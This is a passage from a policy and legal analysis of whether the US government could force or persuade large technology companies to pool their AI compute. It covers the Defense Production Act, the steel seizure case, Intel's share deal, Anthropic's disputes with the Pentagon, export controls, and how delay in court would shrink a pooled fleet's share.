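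Founder control could produce a quick agreement or a stubborn refusal, because other investors can't force the founder to change his mind. His own incentives therefore matter more. If Meta gave away $1 billion of compute, Zuckerberg would bear about $130 million of the loss through his shares, but he might get most of the president's gratitude. Courts distrust such deals, and a controlling shareholder who gains something the others don't may have to prove that the deal was fair to them. Since a 2025 change in Delaware law, he can usually avoid having to prove fairness by getting approval from a committee of independent directors or from a majority of the votes cast by other shareholders.

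No one at Amazon or Microsoft could settle the matter alone, though Bezos's opinion would count for a lot at Amazon. The government would have to convince each company's chief executive and board. Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock could object, but mainly by voting against directors at the annual meeting, which might be ten months away. They would dislike a transfer without payment, but because they tend to own shares in all four companies and Nvidia, they wouldn't much mind if Microsoft lost a contract to Amazon.

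### Intel's sale of shares to the government

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the American government about 10 per cent of its stock. Its directors had faced a demand much like the one for a voluntary transfer described above, but for shares instead of compute. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued, and his case is the best available test of what happens when a board gives in to the White House.

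Intel had already won large federal grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. On 7 August Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his links to China. Tan met him four days later, and Trump afterwards said Tan had walked in "wanting to keep his job". The board met on 14, 20 and 22 August and approved the deal at the third meeting. Intel issued 433.3 million shares, and the government released $8.9 billion in grants. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business before August 2030.

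The lawsuit has since made public the notes of a call between David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and Intel's finance chief. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises Wired's report on them. Shapiro told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive to the company.

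Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that Intel got nothing for its shares because the government already owed it the money. Trump's boast that he had paid nothing for the shares supports this argument, but the complaint's figures weaken it. By the end of June 2025, Intel had claimed only $850 million that it had earned but not yet received. The rest depended on Intel finishing projects, and it had just slowed construction in Ohio. The deal released it from most of those conditions. Getting the money at once, from an administration that had hinted it might withhold the grants, was worth something, but it may have been worth less than the shares, which Trump valued at $11 billion.

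Paisner also says the directors were too frightened to decide independently, because after seeing what had happened to Tan, any of them might have expected a public attack from the president. He adds that the board itself benefited, because the government promised to vote its shares as the directors recommended, with limited exceptions. And Intel's law firm had agreed earlier that year to provide $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, notes that these claims closely follow established Delaware doctrines, even though the other party to the deal was the federal government.

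Intel answers that its board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Its directors also met three times in nine days with lawyers present, which looks much better than the two-hour meeting in *Van Gorkom*. They could add that avoiding the government's anger was a sound business reason to agree, for a company that had lost $19 billion the year before.

The Commerce Department moved the case from the Court of Chancery to a federal court in April 2026. Intel and the government both filed motions to dismiss on 21 May, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Judge Richard Andrews will hear the case on 10 December. If he lets it continue, he will have decided only that the claims deserve a closer look.

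The directors will probably never pay damages. Paisner's stronger argument is that no law allowed the government to take the shares, which would make the contract void. Intel warned investors when it announced the deal that a court might reach this conclusion. If Paisner won on that argument, the ruling would limit the government's power to demand shares but leave largely open whether a board may give in to such a demand.

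His claim about fear matters more for a pooling plan. If presidential threats give directors a personal conflict, almost any "voluntary" transfer of compute could lose the protection of the business judgment rule, so boards would have a strong reason to insist on a formal order. If the court treats fear of retaliation as an ordinary business consideration, the government could get a lot of compute just through requests backed by implied threats.

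### Government stakes in AI companies

The Intel deal was an early one. By July 2026 the administration had made about 30 such deals, according to *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (Taylor-Kale, 2026). Taylor-Kale was the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for industrial base policy. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing firms, including IBM, in return for shares.

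In June Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House staff had been talking to Sam Altman about the idea for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate shares under the plan. The 5 per cent stake OpenAI later proposed would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Techdirt. The administration hadn't agreed on what to do with such shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a national investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them into investment accounts for children.

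OpenAI and Anthropic could defend a donation more easily than Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta could. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The other four are ordinary companies, so their boards would have to explain what shareholders got in return. A small stake wouldn't help a pooling project much anyway. If Alphabet handed over non-voting shares, Page and Brin would keep all their votes. Even voting shares can bring little influence, as at Intel, where the government promised to vote with the board on most matters.

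Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own enough of the largest AI companies to influence their decisions. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on these companies, payable in stock. It would apply to firms with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. A seven-member commission, chosen by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions it thought harmful, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

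The founders of Alphabet and Meta would lose control if the fund received half of all the votes. Page and Brin's share would fall from 52.7 per cent to about 26 per cent, and Zuckerberg's from 61 per cent to about 30 per cent. Directors could not use fiduciary duty as a defence, because a company has to pay its taxes.

The bill would also force large companies to separate their AI business from everything else, within 90 days according to Thomson Reuters. Sanders had admitted a few weeks earlier that a public stake is "complicated" where AI is only part of a company. At Alphabet, somebody would have to decide whether the chips that run search and advertising belong to the AI business. The split would make it much easier for a later government to merge Alphabet's AI business with other labs.

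The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it (Fortune, 2026). The administration's own deals face a legal difficulty, because Congress has clearly authorised only a few agencies to own shares in companies. Taylor-Kale thinks that using the DPA and the CHIPS Act to buy stakes may be illegal, but adds that Congress was considering a change to the DPA that would formally allow it. If Congress makes that change, shareholders at Microsoft or Meta would find it much harder to use Paisner's best argument against a future deal under the DPA.

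## How far the companies could delay or defeat a mandate in court

The boards of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can't refuse a valid order, but they can challenge its validity in court, and all four companies could afford to litigate for years. Winning after two years would gain them little if the government's project had been using their chips the whole time, so they would need a judge to suspend the order early in the case.

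The companies could argue that the DPA doesn't allow the order, that the president has no other power to issue it, that officials had no good reasons for it, or that it punishes a company for its speech. They could also object to the payment, but that probably wouldn't stop the order. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an owner can't block a lawful taking of property for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

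### What the Defense Production Act covers

In early December 2026 the Defense Production Act was days from expiring. A stopgap funding law had extended it from 30 September to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Section by Section*. The stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the act since 1950, so Congress will probably renew it again, perhaps after a lapse.

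An order issued while the act had lapsed would be the easiest kind to challenge, but the president could fall back on two older laws that are still in force. When the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, during the Gulf crisis, President George H. W. Bush told agencies to use those laws to put military orders first. The laws cover goods for the armed forces, so a president who used them for an AI project would have to make it a military one, and lawyers would argue over whether computing time counts as goods.

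While the DPA is in force, the companies' chances in court depend largely on which part of Title I the government uses. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders from the powers to force a company to accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the article the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. He considers the first power well established because agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. If the project asked Microsoft to supply 50,000 H100-equivalents ahead of other customers, Microsoft would probably lose in court.

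A president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. The wording is very broad, but officials have barely used the power since they rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. The Commerce Department's regulations already describe something close to a reserved share of compute, called a "set-aside", which requires a company to keep capacity free for priority orders it hasn't yet received.

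Another regulation gives Meta an argument that the cloud companies lack. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or for one it performs only for itself and hasn't sold in the past two years. Meta has no cloud business, so it could try to reject any order for time on its chips. A company that sells part of what it produces must accept orders up to the portion it has sold. Google's cloud division gets about half of the company's machine learning compute, so the rule, read literally, could let an ordinary priority order reach about half of Alphabet's chips. The department could remove both protections by directing otherwise. The companies would then have to persuade a judge that the act itself doesn't authorize such orders.

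The companies would have some support for challenging a mandate in court. Rozenshtein reports that some agencies think the government can demand a product that a company doesn't normally supply, but that James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also reluctant to find vast powers in vague laws, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But the Defense Production Act exists to direct private industry, so judges should expect it to allow some compulsion.

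The government's case gets weaker the further a demand moves from what a company already sells. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell time on AI chips as an ordinary product. None of the four companies sells control of a whole data centre to a buyer who can lock out its staff, or offers to merge its AI lab with someone else's. A forced merger has another problem, because Title I expressly excludes employment contracts. The government could perhaps make Alphabet hand over its models, but it couldn't use the act to make Google DeepMind's researchers work for a new employer.

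The companies could also argue that an order for half of their chips would control the general distribution of compute in the civilian market, which would require the president to make Title I's findings about scarcity and disruption. This requirement probably wouldn't protect them for long, since Microsoft's finance chief has said that demand exceeds supply.

### Buying the chips before the companies do

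*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes a use of the act that would avoid most of these disputes. The government would build its own cloud for defence and public research, buying GPUs under Title III and using Title I to make chipmakers fill its orders first.

Dodge argues that GPUs easily qualify under the act. In 2003 Congress widened the act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and expressly counted computer systems as infrastructure. President Reagan used the act to support research on machine intelligence in the 1980s. Title III purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but a president can waive the requirement by declaring an emergency or a severe shortfall, and Dodge says presidents often do.

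Money is a tighter limit, because the fund that pays for such purchases can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year. That would buy 25,000 H100s at around $30,000 each, compared with the 6.6 million H100-equivalents in half of the four companies' fleets. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service. That could buy roughly a million H100s, but the Pentagon wants the money for missiles, chemicals, minerals and other supplies.

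Legally, though, the plan looks much safer than seizing a data centre, because Nvidia already sells chips to anyone who can pay. It would harm Microsoft and Meta only as customers whose chips arrive late. They could sue the government over the orders, but they couldn't collect damages from Nvidia for the delay, because section 707 protects a supplier that complies.

### The steel seizure case

If the DPA doesn't allow an order, the government might claim that the president's general powers do. The leading case on those powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from the Korean War.

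On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He said the troops couldn't do without steel. The company presidents stayed in charge of the mills but answered to the government. The companies went to court at once, and on 29 April a district judge ruled the seizure illegal and blocked it. An appeals court put the ruling on hold the next day. On 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure began, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

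Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized Truman's order. Lower courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. In his view, the president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Where Congress hasn't expressed a view, whether the president has the power to act depends on the circumstances.

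A priority order under Title I, with the right findings, would have Congress's permission. A takeover of whole data centres would be much closer to Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills. The DPA's requisition power, in Title II, was still in force then, but the government admitted it hadn't met the conditions for using it. Lawyers for Amazon would say Congress withdrew that power when it let Title II expire in 1953. The government would reply that Title I still lets the president allocate "facilities", which the act defines to include services relating to the use of a building. But Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles, which suggests it didn't think allocating a building meant taking possession of it.

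One of the laws that Bush used in 1991, the Selective Service Act, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order. This power applies only to articles and materials for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A company that accepted the order under protest would give the president no grounds to use it.

*Youngstown* helps the companies most against a takeover. The Court ruled against Truman even though he was fighting a war with more than 200,000 American troops in Korea. A president who had asked Congress for pooling powers and failed to get them would be in a particularly weak position, because the companies could cite the failed bill.

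### Arbitrary orders and punished speech

Courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary if officials ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reasons. An order for half of each company's chips could fail this test because officials don't know how the companies divide up their chips. They would struggle to explain why they needed half and what the loss would do to hospitals or banks that use the companies' cloud services.

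This argument would often only delay a mandate. The usual remedy is for officials to decide again and give better reasons, which might take a few weeks. The argument also works only against agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't one, so a demand he signed himself would be harder to attack this way than one from the Commerce Department.

To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the First Amendment protected something it said and that officials acted against it because of that speech. The best evidence is usually what the officials said. An order that took the same percentage of compute from all four companies would offer little evidence of retaliation. Amazon would have a better case if the government ordered it alone to give up chips a week after Jeff Bezos criticised the president.

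A company could also object that the government was compelling it to speak. That objection wouldn't help against an order for compute, because running somebody else's program on servers expresses nothing. It could matter in a forced merger if the new management made a lab retrain its models. Rozenshtein considers the law on this unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of posts is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

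He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI was relying on an old law that fills gaps in court procedure, while the DPA explicitly lets the government compel companies.

### What it takes to suspend an order

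A preliminary injunction blocks a government action while the lawsuit about it continues. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win and that without an injunction it will probably suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. It must also show that the balance of harm favours it and that an injunction would be in the public interest. In cases against the government, judges usually treat these last two requirements as one.

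A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, while considering whether to grant an injunction. Rozenshtein thinks a company that received a DPA order would probably comply under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and immediately ask for a restraining order. A judge might grant one within days, but the project could be running on the company's chips by then.

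The cloud companies would struggle to show irreparable harm. If the government paid Microsoft its normal price, Microsoft would lose little that money couldn't replace, apart from some customers' goodwill. A company whose own lab missed a training run could more plausibly argue that it would never catch up. A forced merger would give the companies their strongest argument, because a court couldn't undo what a rival's researchers had learned. The companies would also find it easier to show irreparable harm if no law authorised the order. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel firms could sue for damages later, and the Supreme Court replied that it wasn't clear they could recover anything for an unlawful seizure.

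Even a company with a strong claim could lose if the government cited national security. In *Winter*, environmental groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because it was probably harming whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy challenged. It accepted senior officers' statements that the Navy needed realistic training, and decided that this need outweighed the harm to whales, even if the groups were right about that harm.

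Judges defer in such cases partly because they know less than the officials do. They can read classified evidence, but they have few ways to check it, and the company's lawyers may not see it. A judge who wrongly blocks a weapons programme may also do damage that no appeal can undo, and the Constitution makes the president responsible for the armed forces. These concerns don't make judges less able to interpret a statute, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. The companies would therefore do better to argue that the DPA doesn't cover the order than to dispute that China is catching up.

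They would probably also have some choice of court. Companies can generally challenge a federal order in the district where they have their headquarters, in Seattle for Microsoft and Amazon and in northern California for Alphabet and Meta. Appeals from both places go to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges can grant an injunction on a somewhat weaker claim if the company would suffer much more than the government. But the government could ask the Supreme Court to suspend the injunction, and in 2025 the Court granted most of the Trump administration's requests to suspend such orders.

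An injunction for one company might not help the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally can't block a policy for people who haven't sued. If Microsoft won and Meta hadn't gone to court, the project could keep using Meta's chips.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The closest recent test was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks over how the military could use its Claude models broke down, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon threatened a DPA order but never issued one. Instead, in early March 2026,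 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and stopped defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, one of which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting it. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August the San Francisco court found the designation it was reviewing unlawful. It held that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

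In Washington, Anthropic lost at both stages. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed one company's limited financial loss against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had good grounds to see the continued use of Claude as a security risk.

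On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

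The two results concern different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the same company brought similar complaints about the same dispute, and one court stopped the Pentagon within three weeks while the other let it continue for more than six months. A challenge to a pooling order could be just as unpredictable, and the choice of judges might matter as much as the quality of the arguments.

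Microsoft or Alphabet would have one advantage over Anthropic. The Washington judges were deciding whether the military may refuse to buy something. The government, like any customer, has a lot of freedom to refuse a purchase, but it has less freedom to force a company to sell. However, the judges were reluctant to interfere with the supply of AI in wartime, and that reluctance would easily extend to a dispute about compute. A company asking them to cut off a military project's chips would also be asking for more than Anthropic did.

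### Amazon's suit over the JEDI contract

In October 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon had expected to win the contract and sued in November in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. It alleged, among other things, that Trump had interfered because he disliked Jeff Bezos.

On 13 February 2020, less than three months after Amazon sued, Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith ordered work on the contract to stop. She found that the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in evaluating the data storage Microsoft offered in one part of its bid. She didn't base the order on the claim about Trump. Amazon had to put up $42 million in case she turned out to be wrong.

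The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and in September 2020 confirmed its choice of Microsoft. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claims of political interference, which meant that Amazon's lawyers might get to question senior officials. On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying that its needs had changed. The contract had produced almost nothing in 20 months, and Amazon never had to prove that Trump interfered.

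Amazon's 2020 injunction against the Pentagon is the best evidence that one of the four companies can stop a defence computing project through the courts, and it was granted because of a fairly technical mistake. Officials who drafted a pooling order in a hurry would probably make several. But the Pentagon could wait in 2020 because it had other clouds to use. The law on contract bids also gives losing bidders detailed rules to enforce, which a company fighting a DPA order wouldn't have. And Amazon's injunction blocked a service the Pentagon didn't yet have. If a project were already running on Amazon's chips, an injunction would have to interrupt it.

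### The antitrust cases against Google and Meta

People often cite the antitrust cases as proof that large technology companies can outlast the government. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, but on 2 September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He instead ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and restricted its exclusive deals. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020, seeking to separate it from Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found that Meta didn't currently have a monopoly.

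In early 2026 Google and the Justice Department both appealed in the search case, and the Federal Trade Commission appealed the Meta ruling. In a separate case, another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology, but the dispute over whether it should sell its advertising exchange was still unresolved at the end of that year.

The delay helped both companies because their markets changed during it. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the search case, since Google now faced competitors that had barely existed when the trial was being prepared. Boasberg was impressed by how much time people now spent on TikTok and YouTube. The government might have won more if it had reached trial within a year.

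These cases are still a poor guide to a pooling order. The government was asking a court to change something, so Google kept Chrome and Meta kept Instagram during the litigation. A company challenging a DPA order would have to ask the court to block it, and without an injunction the project would have the company's chips throughout the case, even if it lasted five years.

### What a delay is worth

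If a judge blocked the order and the case took a long time, the chips would lose much of their importance in the meantime, as would a seized fleet that got no new chips. If total compute doubles every T months, a fixed fleet that the courts delay for D months falls to 2^(−D/T) of its former share. The JEDI contract took about 20 months from award to cancellation. If compute doubled every 10 months, a delay that long would reduce the fleet's share to a quarter of what it was.

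Compute has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months. At that rate, the fleet's share would fall to 16 per cent of its original level over 20 months.

| Delay | A case that took about this long | Share left if compute doubles every 10 months | Share left if it doubles every 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
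| 2 months | Steel seizure, from order to Supreme Court ruling | 87% | 83% |
| 6.5 months | Anthropic's Washington suit, from filing to ruling | 64% | 55% |
| 20 months | JEDI, from award to cancellation | 25% | 16% |
| 59 months | Google search case, from filing to remedy | 2% | 0.5% |

If the government had ordered half of the four companies' chips into a pool at the end of 2025 and received them 20 months late, those chips' share of the world's AI compute would have fallen from about a third to about 5 per cent. The project could still have run the same programs on them, but it would no longer have had a commanding lead. For a president who wanted the chips in order to stay ahead of China, the delay could defeat the purpose even if the government won the case.

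The last row is only an illustration, because nobody expects compute to keep tripling for five years. Growth could slow much sooner if chip factories or power stations can't keep up. With a doubling time of 14 months, a 20-month delay would leave the fleet with 37 per cent of its former share.

The government could avoid most of this effect by drafting the order differently. If it demanded half of whatever AI chips a company owned on the first day of each month, the pool would grow as the company added chips. A 20-month delay would still set the project back 20 months, but the project would then get half of a much larger fleet. The companies would object that nobody could say how much such an order would eventually take, and a judge might agree. A priority order to Nvidia for new chips would give the government the same advantage and raise fewer legal doubts.

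If no judge grants an injunction, a long case would hurt the companies instead. The project would have their chips while those chips were still a large share of the world's compute. A company that won after 20 months would get back older hardware, and the world would by then have about six times as much compute.

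## What the government can threaten and offer

A company with a fair chance of winning in court might still decide not to sue. Suppose pooling would cost Microsoft $10 billion, and suing would have a 30 per cent chance of blocking the order. Suing would then save Microsoft $3 billion on average, before legal fees. Microsoft would do better to comply if officials could make it lose $4 billion for suing, by cancelling contracts or delaying licences, or if they offered it terms worth $4 billion that they would withdraw once it sued.

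Threats and offers only change a company's decision if they depend on what the company does. Microsoft has no reason to drop a lawsuit to avoid a tariff that it will pay either way. A company may fight an order that seems too small to be worth fighting, because giving way easily could lead to a bigger demand next time.

### The main means of pressure

| Means of pressure | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
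| Cloud and defence contracts | Main Pentagon cloud contract: up to $9 billion from 2022 to 2028, shared by four companies | Agencies need the services |
| Export licences for chips and models | Alphabet and Microsoft earn about half of their revenue abroad | Refusals also hurt American exports |
| Power and land permits | Faster federal review for projects above $500 million or 100 megawatts | States and towns issue most permits |
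| Antitrust enforcement | Amazon trial scheduled for February 2027; Google and Meta cases on appeal | Judges decide, slowly |
| Tariffs and taxes | 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips, announced in January 2026 | Hard to aim at one company; Congress writes tax law |

The Pentagon's cloud contract is small compared with these companies' revenue. If the Pentagon spent the full $9 billion evenly across suppliers and years, each of the four suppliers would get about $400 million a year, while Amazon's cloud division took in about $129 billion in 2025. Civilian agencies are also large customers, especially of Microsoft.

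A ban that reaches a company's other customers can do more damage. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that threat in February 2026. In mid-July the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued that fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The Pentagon would have even more trouble doing without Microsoft, whose software its staff use every day.

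The federal government has limited power over data centre permits. President Trump's July 2025 order on data centres offers large projects a faster federal review, and the Energy Department has chosen four of its own sites to host data centres. Officials can withdraw that help, but they can't easily stop a project on private land that has state and local approval. Federal land has become more attractive to companies as more towns ban data centres. Trump backed more data centres when he met technology executives in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

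Antitrust cases take years, but the government can offer to settle one at any time. It could offer Google an easier settlement over advertising technology in return for compute. A judge would have to approve a settlement with the Justice Department and might object to such an obvious trade. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies negotiating with the task force would know that he also enforces antitrust law.

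Tariffs can take effect much sooner. The January 2026 tariff exempted chips for American data centres. If Trump ended that exemption and extended the tariff to every AI chip, $100 billion of imports would cost another $25 billion. But this would punish companies that cooperated as well as those that didn't, and slow the construction he wants to encourage. He can't remove the tax break for servers by himself, because Congress wrote it into law.

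### Export controls as a threat

Officials have been most open about threatening export controls. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use them and other executive powers if AI companies don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael is another vice chair of the task force, responsible for the government's relationship with the labs. He was talking about how labs handle dangerous models and made no threat about compute, but an official who had used export controls in one dispute could try them in another.

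The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had sent Nvidia similar letters about chips for China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

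Michael and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. Michael says the government found the model had been jailbroken, meaning users had got round its safety limits, and that Anthropic refused to pull it back. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both agree that it happened very fast. Michael says the controls came two hours after the refusal, which is much less time than a company would need to get a restraining order.

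The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic hadn't challenged the controls in court. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring companies faster and better results than a lawsuit. The evidence that negotiation is faster is thin, since it took 18 days here and Anthropic had won an injunction against the Pentagon in 17. Anthropic had a better reason to negotiate, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, which would have left it with fewer arguments than it had against the Pentagon.

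A similar letter could hurt Alphabet badly, because it sells Gemini worldwide and uses it in its own products. Microsoft and Amazon would be vulnerable because they host models, and the June controls covered access to a model as well as the model itself. All of them could also lose the work of foreign engineers. Lawfare reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban would lock most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules normally treat like other Americans. But suddenly losing even a quarter of a research team would still do serious damage.

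Chip export licences matter less to the cloud companies for now. In September 2025 the administration let Microsoft ship the equivalent of 60,400 older Nvidia A100 chips to the United Arab Emirates. That is about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or half a per cent of the computing power Microsoft owned at the end of that year. Withholding licences would be a stronger threat if the companies built more of their data centres abroad.

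Using this power also has drawbacks for the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the June decision made the administration's programme to promote American AI abroad look irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign customers can use Chinese models that anyone may download, as Singapore did for its national model. If pooling were meant to keep the United States ahead of China, officials would have to weigh those lost customers against the compute they hoped to gain.

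### Redirecting new chips

The government could avoid some of this bargaining by taking a share of new chips instead of installed ones. It could do so through priority orders to Nvidia, like those in Dodge's plan for a public cloud. Officials would need separate orders to Alphabet or its chip suppliers to get Alphabet's TPUs.

Taking a share of new chips could build a large pool quickly because most AI chips are new. If the world's stock of compute keeps tripling every year, two-thirds of it will always be less than a year old, and a government that takes a fixed share f of new chips will hold f × (1 − 3^(−t)) of the world's compute after t years.

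| Share of new chips taken | Share of world compute after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 25% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Half of the four companies' fleets amounted to about a third of the world's compute at the end of 2025. To get the same share from new chips, the government would have to take half of them for a year. Taking a quarter for six months would give it 11 per cent of the world's compute, somewhat more than OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. Installation would add about three months. If the world's compute only doubled each year, taking a quarter of new chips would give the government 7 per cent after six months and 12.5 per cent after a year.

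Finding somewhere to put the chips would be harder. If Epoch AI's growth forecast for 2026 was right, the world's stock is now about 60 million H100-equivalents. A quarter of the next six months' chips would then come to 11 million, which would need 12 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips at the end of 2025. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the government has nothing close to 12 gigawatts ready.

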